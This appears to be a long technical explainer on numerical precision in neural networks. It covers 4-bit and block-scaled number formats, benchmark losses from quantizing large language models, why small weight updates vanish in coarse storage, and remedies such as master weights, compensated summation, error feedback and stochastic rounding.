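# Numerical precision for learning and for inference, in neural networks and in the brain

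## Numbers used in running a network and in training it

A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions whose results depend on a large set of stored numbers, its weights. Training finds the weights, and inference runs the network with them fixed. Precision is how finely the computer can store each number, which depends on how many bits it uses and how the number format divides them. Companies now release large language models in which most weights use about 4 bits each, and these models score close to their 16-bit originals. Their training still uses 16 or 32 bits for some quantities.

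Does learning need more precise numbers than using what was learned? And is the answer the same for brains, which learn through connections whose strengths are rather coarse and have no obvious place to keep a 32-bit copy of those strengths? The second question matters for estimates of the brain's computation, because some of them count the signals between cells and leave out learning.

### Floating-point formats

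Most of the numbers in a network are floating-point numbers, the binary form of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, a few hold the exponent (the power of two to multiply by), and the rest hold the mantissa (the digits after the leading 1). For example, 6.5 is +1.625 × 2².

Exponent bits set a format's range, from the smallest to the largest magnitude it can hold, and mantissa bits set its resolution. With *m* mantissa bits there are 2ᵐ evenly spaced values from each power of two up to the next, so the spacing doubles at each power of two. With three mantissa bits, for example, the next value after 1 is 1.125, and the next after 128 is 144.

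| Format | Sign, exponent and mantissa bits | Largest value | Step between 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1, 8, 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.00000012 |
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.0078 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 1, 5, 2 | 57,344 | 0.25 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1, 4, 3 | 448 | 0.125 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 1, 2, 1 | 6 | 0.5 |

The labels in brackets give the number of exponent and mantissa bits. BF16 has about the same range as FP32 but lower resolution, with 128 values from 1 up to 2 where FP32 has about 8.4 million. Range fails when a number is too big for its format, and resolution fails when a number falls between two available values. The two failures have different remedies.

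### Four bits and a shared scale

Four bits have sixteen possible patterns. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a report by the chip company NVIDIA, lists the values they encode: ±0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6. Only fifteen of these are distinct, since the two zeros are equal. The gaps widen as the values get larger in magnitude. The widest is between 4 and 6, where a value of 5 has to be rounded to 4 or 6, a change of a fifth of its size.

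On their own, these values would not work for a network whose weights are mostly small fractions, since a weight of 0.02 would round to zero. A shared scale solves this problem. *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning* (2023) defines a block of *k* numbers as one scale *X* and *k* small elements *Pᵢ*, where the number in position *i* is *X* × *Pᵢ*. The scale sets the block's order of magnitude, so each element's four bits only have to encode differences within the block.

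Two versions of this idea are in use. MXFP4, an open industry standard, puts 32 values in a block and allows only powers of two as scales. NVIDIA's NVFP4 puts 16 values in a block and stores the scale in FP8 (E4M3). *Golden Ruler* (2026) points out that this gives NVFP4 eight scale steps per doubling, compared with one for MXFP4. NVFP4's scales cover a narrower range as a result, so it adds a single FP32 scale for the whole array of numbers. *MXCode* (2026) calculates storage per number as the bits per element plus the bits of the scale divided by the block size. That makes 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits for MXFP4 and 4 + 8/16 = 4.5 bits for NVFP4.

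An example in NVIDIA's guide to making 4-bit models uses a block of just four numbers, 10, 20, 30 and 40. The usual NVFP4 method chooses a scale that maps the largest number to 6, which here is 40/6 = 6.67. The nearest value in E4M3 is 6.5 (leaving aside the array-wide scale). Dividing by 6.5 gives 1.54, 3.08, 4.62 and 6.15, which round to 1.5, 3, 4 and 6, and multiplying back gives 9.75, 19.5, 26 and 39. Three of the numbers lose 2.5% of their value, but the 30 loses 13% because the grid has no value between 4 and 6.

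Mapping the block's largest number to 4 instead gives a scale of 10, and every number in the block then lands exactly on the grid. MXFP4 cannot use a scale of 6.5 or 10 because its scales must be powers of two. Under the rule in *Simulation of Custom-Precision OCP MX Block Floating-Point Formats and Arithmetic* (2026), the scale is the largest power of two no greater than the block's maximum, here 32, divided by the largest power of two among the 4-bit values, which is 4. This gives a scale of 8. Three of the four numbers then fall exactly halfway between grid values, and the standard tie-breaking rule rounds each of them down.

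| Original | NVFP4, scale 6.5 | NVFP4, scale 10 | MXFP4, scale 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.75 | 10 | 8 |
| 20 | 19.5 | 20 | 16 |
| 30 | 26 | 30 | 32 |
| 40 | 39 | 40 | 32 |
| Mean squared error | 4.33 | 0 | 22 |

MXFP4 does worse in this example than it would on some other blocks, but the example shows how much depends on the scale and how one large number reduces the precision of the others in its block. If the block had also contained a 1, dividing it by the scale of 6.5 would have given 0.15, which rounds to zero.

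NVIDIA's software tried both placements on every block of 4-bit weights in Nemotron 3 Ultra, a language model the company released in June 2026, and kept the better one for each block. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), this cut the typical squared error of the rounded weights by 16.4%. A fuller search over scales cut the error by another 27.1%, but the model's test scores did not consistently improve. Rounding error in the weights evidently predicts only loosely how well the rounded network works, at least once the error is this small.

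### One layer through one training step

Most of the arithmetic in a language model happens in linear layers. A linear layer takes a list of numbers *x*, the activations from the layer below, and multiplies it by a table of weights *W* to produce *y* = *Wx*. For example, with weights 2 and −1 and inputs 3 and 1, the output is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. This is called the forward multiplication, and the forward pass repeats it layer after layer to produce the network's output. Inference needs only the forward pass.

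Training goes on. Suppose that the right output was 4, and measure the error as half the squared difference. The slope of the error with respect to the output is then 5 − 4 = 1, meaning that a small rise in the output would raise the error by the same amount. (In a deep network this slope comes down from the layer above.) The backward pass uses it in two multiplications:

- Multiplying the slope by the weights gives the activation gradients, here 2 and −1. They describe how the error depends on each input, and the layer below needs them for its own backward pass.
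- Multiplying the slope by the inputs gives the weight gradients, here 3 and 1. They describe how the error depends on each weight.

So far no weight has changed. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. In its simplest form, it subtracts from each weight that weight's gradient times a small number, the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weights go from 2 and −1 to 1.97 and −1.01, and the same inputs now produce 4.90, a little closer to 4.

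| Step | Calculation | Result in the example | Part of inference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward multiplication | weights × inputs | output 5 | Yes |
| Activation gradients | weights × output slope | 2, −1 | No |
| Weight gradients | inputs × output slope | 3, 1 | No |
| Optimizer step | weights − learning rate × weight gradients | 1.97, −1.01 | No |

For a layer with *a* inputs and *b* outputs, each of the three matrix multiplications takes about 2*ab* floating-point operations (FLOP) per example, half of them multiplications and half additions. A training step therefore takes about three times as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The optimizer step adds little because it updates each weight only once per step, while the matrix multiplications are repeated for every example in a large batch.

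Large models rarely use the simple subtraction. The common choice is an optimizer called Adam, which keeps two running averages for every weight: *m*, an average of recent gradients *g*, and *s*, an average of their squares. With the settings that NVIDIA used for a 12-billion-weight model in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, and leaving out minor corrections, each step does the following:

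*m* ← 0.9 *m* + 0.1 *g*

*s* ← 0.95 *s* + 0.05 *g*²

weight ← weight − learning rate × *m* / √*s*

The two averages make up the optimizer state, which carries information from one step to the next, as the weights do. Training uses activations and their gradients within a single step and then discards them.

In NVIDIA's 4-bit training method, most linear layers take FP4 inputs for all three multiplications. The chip adds up the products in higher precision, so "4-bit" describes only the inputs. The stored weights, the weight gradients and the optimizer state all stay in FP32. Together they take four 32-bit numbers, or 16 bytes, per weight during training, compared with 0.56 bytes per weight in a finished NVFP4 model. The toy layer suggests why training needs the extra precision. Its first weight moved from 2 to 1.97, but the FP4 values on either side of 2 are 1.5 and 3, so a plain 4-bit store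 could not have recorded the change. Training programs apply such changes to a higher-precision copy of the weights, called the master weights.

### What inference loses at 4 bits

To tell whether learning needs more precision than inference, we first need to know how little inference needs. Two models that NVIDIA released in 2026 give a baseline, because the company published scores for the 16-bit and 4-bit versions of each.

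Nemotron 3 Ultra is a mixture-of-experts model with 550 billion weights. Many of its layers contain hundreds of sub-networks, called experts, and send each token (a word or piece of a word) through only a few of them. Rounding reduced the model from 1,121 GB to 352.3 GB, with an average of 5.03 bits per weight. Only the experts used selectively in this way run in NVFP4, with both weights and activations in 4 bits. The experts that process every token use FP8, as does part of the rest of the model, and the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones, stayed in BF16.

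Nemotron 3.5 Lightning is much smaller, at 30 billion weights, and shrank from 66 GB to 22 GB. NVIDIA's engineers rounded many of the weights to NVFP4, left the activations of those layers in 16 bits, and then briefly trained the rounded model to imitate the original's outputs, which is called distillation (NVIDIA, 2026).

| Test | Ultra, BF16 | Ultra, 4-bit | Lightning, BF16 | Lightning, 4-bit |
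|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 87.0 | 87.9 | 76.5 | 74.4 |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 26.7 | 26.1 | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Scientific programming (SciCode) | 44.6 | 43.5 | 32.5 | 30.7 |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 71.9 | 69.7 | 52.2 | 52.6 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 56.4 | 53.9 | 24.4 | 25.8 |
| Web research (BrowseComp) | 44.4 | 41.4 | 39.5 | 40.0 |
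| Reasoning over long documents (AA-LCR) | 65.4 | 65.5 | 52.4 | 48.5 |

NVIDIA reports a median score recovery of 98.97% for Lightning, meaning that on the middle test of the set, the 4-bit model kept that share of the 16-bit model's score. Rounding without distillation did about as well, at 99.24%, though distillation helped more when the engineers rounded more of the network. The score on the long-document test fell by nearly 4 points, more than the median suggests. For Ultra, the clearest losses are 2 to 3 points on software, command-line and web tasks, where the model must take many steps in a row. Some of that loss may be unrelated to precision, since NVIDIA ran the two versions of Ultra on different releases of the serving software.

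Adding bits back helped little. NVIDIA tested an unfinished version of Ultra at averages from 4.85 to 7.19 bits per weight. The long-document score rose from 62.3 at 4.85 bits to 64.7 at 5.03 bits and then levelled off, and the other tests showed no gain beyond noise. Some of Ultra's layers carry a running summary of the text, which the network overwrites at every token. NVIDIA kept this summary at a higher precision of 16 bits, with random rounding.

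Ultra may not be a representative baseline. NVIDIA used NVFP4 multiplications during Ultra's pretraining, the long first phase of training on text, so its weights formed under 4-bit rounding and may tolerate it better than an ordinary model's weights would.

Tests from outside NVIDIA gave less favorable results. In *QUASAR*, Counathe, Athiwaratkun and colleagues (2026) rounded several open models to 4 bits and ran them on ten difficult tests. Muse-Glimmer-30B's average score fell only from 57.4 to 55.1 under plain rounding of its weights. Qwen3.5-9B's fell from 60.9 to 39.4 with weights and activations both in NVFP4. The rounded Qwen model still had the same most likely next token as the original 93% of the time, and it was slightly better than the original at finding facts in long texts. But it was much worse at long reasoning. Its score on one set of competition mathematics problems halved,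 from 74.5 to 37.3, and it often failed to finish long answers. Small differences in next-token predictions seem to add up over thousands of tokens.

Further training repaired most of this damage. Distillation with the method that the *QUASAR* paper introduces raised the Qwen model's score to 55.7. Google's 4-bit release of Gemma-4 E4B, which was trained to withstand rounding, averaged 34.0 or 35.6, depending on the format, compared with 38.1 in BF16. Plain rounding stops working below 4 bits. For a small Qwen model with integer weights, the average fell from 68.4 at 16 bits to 62.0 at 4 bits, 13.0 at 3 bits and 1.5 at 2 bits.

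A reasonable baseline is that a large network can run on weights of about 4 to 5 bits and lose a percent or so on most tests, provided that its engineers keep the sensitive layers at higher precision or retrain the network after rounding. Smaller networks without either measure can lose a third of their score. Counathe and colleagues explain that this kind of retraining computes the error with the rounded weights but applies the updates to a full-precision copy, so learning uses finer numbers even when the goal is a 4-bit network.

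### Synapses, strength and plasticity

A brain appears to store much of what it learns in its synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell (neuron) passes signals to another. Neurons signal with spikes, brief electrical pulses of nearly constant size. When a spike arrives at a typical synapse, the sending cell may release a chemical that slightly raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving cell. The size of this effect is the synaptic strength, which corresponds roughly to a weight in a linear layer. Activity can change the strength for hours or much longer. This lasting change, called synaptic plasticity, is the counterpart of the weight update. The comparison is loose, partly because training software runs its forward pass, backward pass and update in turn, while a living synapse transmits and changes during the same period of activity. Neuroscientists also have not settled whether neurons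 calculate anything like the gradients of a backward pass, so the signal that changes a synapse may be much cruder than the gradients in the toy layer above.

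## Why small weight changes disappear in coarse storage

Most single changes to a weight or a synapse are small compared with its stored value, whatever signal causes them. Coarse storage can be precise enough for computation and still fail to record these changes. Much of the extra precision used in training is there to preserve them.

### A sum over inputs and a sum over time

Each output of a layer is a weighted sum of many inputs. Suppose that 10,000 inputs all equal 1 and that rounding has changed each weight by 0.01. If all the errors had the same sign, the output would be off by 100. If their signs are random, most of the error cancels and the output is typically off by about 1, because the sum of independent errors grows only with the square root of their number. Real rounding errors are not fully independent, so they cancel only partially.

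A trained weight is the sum of its starting value and thousands of updates, and the computer rounds the total after each one. If a BF16 weight is 1.0 and an update adds 0.0001, the result rounds back to 1.0, because the next value BF16 can store is about 1.0078. The next update disappears in the same way. After 5,000 such updates the weight should be 1.5, but it is still 1.0. FP32 has steps of about 0.0000001 in this range, so the same updates bring the weight to within 0.0001 of 1.5.

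These errors cannot cancel, because each one is the lost update with its sign reversed. After 5,000 updates, they add up to 5,000 times a single error, whereas random errors would add up to about 70 times. Updates just above the threshold move the weight too far. An update of 0.004 is slightly more than half the gap, so it moves the weight to 1.0078, nearly twice as far as it should.

### How many bits the store needs

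With *m* mantissa bits, the values between 1 and 2 are 2⁻ᵐ apart. An update *u* to a weight of 1 survives ordinary rounding only if it is at least half that gap, or 2⁻⁽ᵐ⁺¹⁾. The gaps grow in proportion to the weight (in jumps, at each power of two), so for a weight of size *w* the condition is roughly

*m* ≥ log₂(*w*/*u*) − 1

As a rule of thumb, the number of mantissa bits needed is log₂(*w*/*u*), where *w* is the weight's size and *u* is the update's size. In the example, *w*/*u* is 10,000, whose base-2 logarithm is 13.3, so the store needs about 13 bits. BF16 has 7, which is far too few, and FP32 has 23, about ten more than needed.

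The spare bits are useful because the rule gives only the number of bits at which updates stop vanishing. With 13 bits, the gap is 0.000122, so each update of 0.0001 would round up to 0.000122, which is 22% too large. Each additional bit halves the largest possible rounding error.

Under this rule, whether an update is lost depends only on its size relative to the weight. Large weights therefore lose more updates than small ones, and a lower learning rate requires finer storage.

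### Early evidence

Researchers noticed that computing and updating need different precision when they first tried to train deep networks with low-precision arithmetic. Courbariaux, David and Bengio (2014), in *Training Deep Neural Networks with Low Precision Multiplications*, used higher precision for the stored weights during updates than for the forward and backward passes. They reasoned that a trained weight is its starting value minus the learning rate times the sum of all its gradients. Each gradient is noisy because it comes from a random sample of examples, and the long sum averages out much of that noise. But each term is small compared with the running total, so the total needs more digits than the terms do.

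The best format tested by Courbariaux and colleagues gave each group of numbers a shared, adjustable scale. With this format, 10 bits for the forward and backward passes and 12 for the updates were enough on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, where the error rate was 14.82%, compared with 14.05% at 32 bits. The same widths were not enough on photographs of house numbers, where the error rate rose from 2.71% to 4.95%. With one fixed scale for the whole network, the passes and the updates both needed 20 bits. Courbariaux and colleagues had expected this format to do badly because activations, gradients and weights have very different ranges. The updates needed two more bits than the passes in the first format and no more in the second, which is weak evidence that updating needs much more precision than computing.

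*Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos and colleagues, 2017) provided stronger support from larger networks. The paper used FP16, a 16-bit format with 5 exponent bits and 10 mantissa bits. A Mandarin speech recognition model lost 80% of its accuracy relative to FP32 training when updates were applied directly to FP16 weights. It matched FP32 when the updates were applied to FP32 master weights, which were rounded to FP16 for the forward and backward passes.

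Narang and colleagues gave two explanations for the loss. The first is FP16's limited range, which turns any magnitude below 2⁻²⁴ (about 0.00000006) into zero. About 5% of the speech model's weight gradients were that small even before multiplication by the learning rate. The second is FP16's limited resolution. Even a representable update can vanish when added to a weight at least 2,048 times larger, a threshold given by the bit-count rule for 10 mantissa bits. BF16's larger exponent largely removes the range problem, but it has three fewer mantissa bits, so updates start to vanish at a ratio of only about 256.

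### Separating storage from computation

In *Revisiting BFloat16 Training*, Zamirai, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested how much rounding the forward and backward passes tolerate when the weights keep their small changes, which the speech experiment does not show. They simulated training on a chip that rounds every result to BF16, then repeated it with one change, keeping the weights in 32 bits. The table also includes a run that used only 16-bit numbers but kept track of the rounding errors in the weights, using a method described below.

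| Task | All 32-bit | All BF16 | BF16, with 32-bit weights | BF16, with tracked errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying small photographs (accuracy) | 95.45 | 94.23 | 95.40 | 95.36 |
| Predicting clicks on advertisements (ranking score) | 80.27 | 78.49 | 80.26 | 80.26 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another (accuracy) | 84.26 | 77.53 | 84.34 | 84.45 |

Restoring precision to the stored weights closed the whole gap, even though the activations, gradients and optimizer state stayed at 16 bits. This is clear evidence that weight storage causes the problem in 16-bit training, rather than the forward and backward passes. It does not show that the same is true with 4-bit passes, whose rounding errors are far larger.

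Zamirai and colleagues also proved a result about where the updates stop. They considered plain gradient subtraction on a model that can fit its data perfectly, so that gradients shrink to zero as the weights approach their best values. Let α be the learning rate, *L* a bound on how fast the gradients grow with distance from the best weights, and ε the relative spacing of the format, which is 1/256 for BF16. Every update rounds away once the distance to the best weights falls below

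ε / (α*L* + ε) × (the smallest of the best weights, in magnitude)

This distance is about 4% of the smallest weight if α*L* is 0.1, and 28% if α*L* is 0.01. Engineers usually lower the learning rate late in training so that the weights settle closer to their best values, but in coarse storage a lower rate makes the weights stop farther from those values.

### Lost updates in 2026

Many programs still train without a higher-precision copy of the weights, although the problem is old and this remedy is well known. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (Singh, 2026) examined open software for further training of robot-control models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In 9 of 12 codebases, a default or documented recipe used BF16 to store the weights being trained and kept no higher-precision copy. Four of the nine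 trained full weight matrices this way. The other five trained small add-on matrices, at learning rates high enough for most full-sized steps to survive rounding.

The fault is easy to miss. Singh read one program's code and marked its default as safe, then found at runtime that the program kept 96.6 million of the 99.9 million trainable weights in BF16.

To measure the effect, Singh trained two models, SmolVLA (0.45 billion weights) and π0.5 (4.1 billion), on ten simulated object-handling tasks, with and without an FP32 copy, and scored each trained model on 500 attempts.

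| Model | Learning rate | Success without FP32 copy | Success with FP32 copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, new plan every 50 actions | 0.0001 (default) | 59.3% | 69.5% |
| SmolVLA, new plan every 10 actions | 0.0001 (default) | 88.4% | 92.6% |
| SmolVLA, new plan every 50 actions | 0.00001 | 4.3% | 49.3% |
| π0.5, new plan every 10 actions | 0.000025 (default) | 89.0% | 97.7% |
| π0.5, new plan every 10 actions | 0.0000025 | 5.1% | 80.9% |

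When all of SmolVLA's trainable weights were in BF16, rounding erased 79% to 99% of the updates at the default learning rate and 96% or more at the lower one. The training error still fell in these runs, so it was a poor indicator of the lost updates. At SmolVLA's default rate, the error ended only slightly higher without the higher-precision copy of the weights (about 0.3, compared with 0.26), but the success rate was 10 points lower.

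The largest gaps in the table come from learning rates that left even the FP32 runs undertrained. At the default rates, which people actually use, the FP32 copy added 4 to 10 points. Singh also compared the two kinds of storage only at equal learning rates. Since BF16 storage loses small updates, it acts like a lower learning rate, and raising the rate might close part of the gap. Some results that Singh cites are consistent with this. In one small language model, the FP32 copy gave a worse final error than BF16 storage at a high learning rate and a better one at two lower rates. Another group found pure BF16 adequate for continued training of language models. Training with coarse storage can therefore work, but the outcome depends on keeping the updates large.

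### Updates that the forward pass cannot see

A similar figure from reinforcement learning means something quite different. In this kind of training, a language model generates answers, and the updates make high-scoring answers more likely. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, trained five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on mathematics problems and compared the BF16 weights before and after each step. About 99% of the weights had not changed, although about 99% of all weights had received a non-zero gradient.

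The changes disappear because the steps are small. Adam scales its steps by the typical size of recent gradients, so they are usually no larger than about the learning rate. Here the learning rate was 0.000003 and a typical weight was around 0.01, about 3,300 times larger. By the bit-count rule, storing the updated weight takes 11 or 12 fraction bits, but BF16 has 7.

These updates still accumulate, because the optimizer adds each one to an FP32 master weight. The program rounds to BF16 only when it copies that weight for the next forward pass. Miahi and Belilovsky estimate that a weight of 0.01 needs about 13 steps in the same direction to move from the middle of one rounding interval into the next. Until then the BF16 copy stays the same, while the master weight keeps the sum of the steps. If the weight were stored only in BF16, each step would be rounded away, and the thirteenth would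 start from the same value as the first. The same share of unchanged BF16 weights can therefore occur when a network is learning well or when it is learning almost nothing, depending on whether the updates are also summed at higher precision.

Miahi and Belilovsky used this effect to send less data between computers. In large training systems, separate computers generate the answers and need updated weights after each step. Sending only the BF16 values that had changed cut the transfer for a 7-billion-weight model from 14 GB to about 108 MB, and the receiving computers got exactly the same weights.

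### Storing the remainder

Master weights solve the problem by using more memory. For each weight, the program keeps 32 bits for the sum and often another 16 for the rounded copy. Even networks whose working weights can only be +1 or −1 usually collect their updates in finer hidden weights. All these schemes preserve the remainder, the difference between the exact sum and the rounded weight, but there are ways to store it that take less memory.

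The master weight already contains all the information in its rounded BF16 copy, so storing both is redundant. *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) instead stores the BF16 weight and an 8-bit correction for the rounding error, 24 bits in total. Eight bits can represent this error precisely because it never exceeds half the gap between neighboring BF16 values. The program can calculate that gap from the BF16 weight, so the correction needs no exponent and only has to mark a position within the gap. The paper reports no measurable loss of quality on standard image and language tasks.

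For the weight of 1.0, the correction changes in steps of about 0.00003. An update of 0.0001 is rounded to three steps, so 5,000 updates take the weight to about 1.46 instead of 1.5. The total falls short because every update in this example has the same rounding error, which the varied updates of real training would mostly avoid.

Compensated summation, also called Kahan summation, uses only ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. This is the method behind the last column of the earlier table. Zamirai and colleagues gave each BF16 weight a second BF16 number to hold the remainder. Each update takes three steps:

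1. Add the stored remainder to the new update.
2. Add the result to the weight and round.
3. Compare the weight's actual change with the intended one, and store the difference as the new remainder.

With updates of 0.0001, the weight stays at 1.0 while the remainder grows to 0.0001, 0.0002 and so on. After about 40 updates, the remainder exceeds half the gap between 1.0 and the next BF16 value, and the weight jumps to that value, 1.0078. This overshoots, so the remainder turns negative and the next updates first cancel it. BF16 can store the remainder accurately because floating-point values are closely spaced near zero. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, plain BF16 training reached 67.1% accuracy, BF16 with compensated summation reached 75.6%, and 32-bit training reached 75.7%.

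Yu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *COLLAGE*, also represented a weight as the sum of two BF16 numbers, but they found that the optimizer state, which is also a running sum, can fail too. They trained BERT, an early language model, with an Adam setting that multiplies the average squared gradient by 0.999 at each step. BF16 has no value between 0.996 and 1, so 0.999 becomes 1.0. The old average then never decays, so the running average can only grow and Adam's steps become too small. Yu and colleagues stored the multiplier and the average in two parts each. The table gives perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better, after the first phase of BERT's training.

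| Weights | Optimizer state | Bytes per weight | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | BF16 | 8 | 8.67 |
| BF16 | FP32 | 12 | 6.23 |
| Two-part BF16 | BF16 | 10 | 5.99 |
| Two-part BF16 | BF16, with two-part average squared gradient | 12 | 5.26 |
| BF16 with FP32 master weights | FP32 | 16 | 5.26 |

Repairing either the weights or the optimizer state recovered most of the loss, but recovering all of it required repairing both. With a multiplier of 0.95 instead of 0.999, however, two-part weights alone matched the full 32-bit method on language models of up to 6.7 billion weights.

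The remainder lost to rounding does not need separate storage. *ECO* (Nikdan, Zandieh and colleagues, 2026) scales it and adds it to the optimizer's running average of gradients, which training already stores. That average feeds into every later update, so the lost amount returns gradually. If the average keeps 90% of its value at each step, the next update restores 10% of the lost change, the following one restores 9%, and so on until all of it has returned. Nikdan and colleagues used this method to train language models of up to 2.1 billion weights, stored in FP8 with no master copy, and nearly matched the results of training with a master copy. They also adapted a 16-billion-weight model with 4-bit integer weights.

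Two other remedies don't require storing the remainder. One is to round at random, so that small updates survive on average. The other is to use multiplicative updates, which change a weight by a percentage, so the steps grow along with the gaps between storable values. But these updates cannot move a weight away from zero or change its sign, and their steps become tiny near zero. *M+Adam* (Liang, Loeschcke and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines multiplicative steps with ordinary ones. In language models of up to 1 billion weights, stored in BF16, FP8 or NVFP4, this combination gave better results than the usual form of Adam with the same storage.

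### One bit per update

Individual updates can be extremely crude if the system keeps the remainder that rounding leaves off. Seide, Fu and colleagues (2014) tested this in *1-Bit Stochastic Gradient Descent and Application to Data-Parallel Distributed Training*, using several machines that had to exchange their gradients at every step. They cut each gradient value in a speech recognition network to a single bit before sending it. Accuracy hardly suffered as long as each machine added the error from one round to its gradients in the next, a technique called error feedback.

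Suppose that a machine has to send an update of 0.2 five times but can only send +1 or −1. If it keeps no remainder, it sends +1 every time, for a total of 5 instead of 1. If it keeps a remainder, it first sends +1 and records the overshoot as −0.8. Adding the next 0.2 gives −0.6, so it sends −1 and records a remainder of 0.4. The five messages are +1, −1, +1, −1 and +1, which add up to exactly 1 even though the individual messages are far from 0.2 and two have the wrong sign.

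Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues (2019), in *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes*, showed that training can fail without the remainder. In one of their examples, the gradient is 4 on a quarter of the steps and −1 on the rest. Its average is +0.25, so the weight should go down, but the signs average −0.5, so the weight goes up. They proved that with error feedback the remainder stays bounded and that, for smooth error functions, training eventually converges as fast as with uncompressed gradients. Their explanation is that the missing information eventually arrives, and that gradients change little in the meantime. In their image classification experiments, sending signs and a shared scale matched ordinary training with about 64 times less communication.

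These systems use one bit per value only in the messages between machines. Each machine still adds the messages to weights stored at high precision and keeps a high-precision remainder for each weight. Miahi and Belilovsky also combined compact messages with precise local storage when several machines trained one model by reinforcement learning. Each machine sent only the 4% to 5% of changes large enough to alter a BF16 weight and kept the rest in an FP32 buffer. Accuracy sometimes lagged in the first rounds, while the buffers filled, but by the end it matched the accuracy of training in which machines exchanged every change.

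## Rounding by chance so that small changes survive on average

Stochastic rounding rounds each result up or down at random, with odds that make the errors average out to zero. Unlike the methods described so far, it neither stores the part of an update that rounding cuts off nor makes the updates larger.

### The rule and its average

Suppose that a number *x* lies between two neighboring storable values, *a* below it and *b* above it. Ordinary rounding picks the nearer one. Stochastic rounding picks *b* with probability

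*p* = (*x* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*)

and picks *a* otherwise. A number three quarters of the way from *a* to *b* therefore rounds up three times out of four. The expected result is

*p* × *b* + (1 − *p*) × *a* = *a* + *p* × (*b* − *a*) = *a* + (*x* − *a*) = *x*

The rule takes little computation. A BF16 number has the same layout as the first 16 bits of an FP32 number, so a program can add a random 16-bit integer to the last 16 bits of an FP32 result, then drop those 16 bits. If the addition carries over, the BF16 value goes up by one step. For 1.0001, the last 16 bits hold the number 839, so 839 of the 65,536 possible random integers cause a carry, or 1.28% of them.

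### How far a weight strays

In the earlier example, a BF16 weight of 1.0 received 5,000 updates of 0.0001, and ordinary rounding lost all of them. The gap to the next value is 1/128, or about 0.0078. With stochastic rounding, each update has a 1.28% chance of moving the weight by that whole gap. The expected number of moves in 5,000 updates is 64, so the expected final weight is 1 + 64/128 = 1.5, which equals the exact sum.

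The actual number of moves varies, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. If Δ is the gap, one rounding has a variance of Δ²*p*(1 − *p*). The variances of independent roundings add up, so after *n* updates the standard deviation of the weight is

Δ × √(*n* *p* (1 − *p*)) = 0.0078 × √(5,000 × 0.0128 × 0.9872) ≈ 0.062

About two thirds of such weights would end up between 1.44 and 1.56. Ordinary rounding misses the target by 0.5 every time. Stochastic rounding removes this bias but adds variance, so it typically misses by about 0.06 in a random direction.

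When the updates are much smaller than the gap, the standard deviation is roughly √(*D*Δ), where *D* is the total distance that the updates should have moved the weight. Cutting the updates into smaller pieces does not reduce this spread, but a finer grid does. The spread also grows more slowly than the distance, so it matters less as training goes on:

| Updates | Intended change | Standard deviation | Ratio |
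|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 124% |
| 500 | 0.05 | 0.020 | 39% |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 0.062 | 12% |

After 50 updates, about half of such weights have not moved, and the rest have moved too far. The same trade-off arises in models of synapses that jump at random between a few strengths. The weight example is favorable because all its updates have the same sign. Updates with opposite signs cancel in the intended change, but each still adds rounding noise, so *D* must include movement in both directions.

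Averaging over many weights helps too. If every weight in the earlier sum of 10,000 inputs of 1 had gone through these 5,000 updates, the output should have risen by 5,000. Stochastic rounding would leave it off by about 6, and ordinary rounding by the full 5,000. Training also corrects some of the noise. It computes each gradient from the stored weights, so if a jump makes the network worse, later gradients tend to push the weight back.

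### Sixteen bits in place of 32

Researchers had tried random rounding of weight updates in small networks by 1992. Gupta, Agrawal and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Learning with Limited Numerical Precision*, tested it on deeper networks for recognizing images. They stored the weights, activations, gradients and updates as 16-bit fixed-point numbers, which have no exponent and are evenly spaced. With 14 bits after the binary point, for example, neighboring numbers differ by 2⁻¹⁴, or about 0.00006. Only the sums inside each matrix multiplication used more bits, and each sum was rounded once, at the end.

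On handwritten digits, a network without convolutions (filters that scan the image) had an error rate of 1.4% in 32-bit training. Ordinary rounding matched this with 14 fractional bits but did worse with fewer. Stochastic rounding worked with as few as 8. The convolutional networks were more demanding:

| Task | 32-bit error | Ordinary rounding | Stochastic, 14 fractional bits | Stochastic, 12 fractional bits |
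|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.77% | did not converge | 0.83% | 0.90% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 24.6% | collapsed early in training | 25.4% | 28.8% |

The network with the 28.8% error rate in the last column had stopped improving. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to shrinking gradients and a falling learning rate, which made successful updates rare. After 100 passes through the photographs, they added 4 bits to the format. The error rate approached the 32-bit result within another 15 to 20 passes, so the network needed finer storage only for the last part of its training.

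Gupta and colleagues also built a prototype circuit for the multiplications. The units that did the random rounding added less than 4% to its hardware.

### Language models stored entirely in BF16

Early attempts to train language models in BF16 with stochastic rounding gave worse results than mixed precision, which keeps FP32 master weights. Perplexity was 7% higher for BERT in one comparison, and prediction error was 2% higher for a 420-million-weight model in another. These experiments used the same settings for both methods, but Ozkara, Yu and Park (2025) argued in *Stochastic Rounding for LLM Training* that stochastic rounding needs a higher learning rate.

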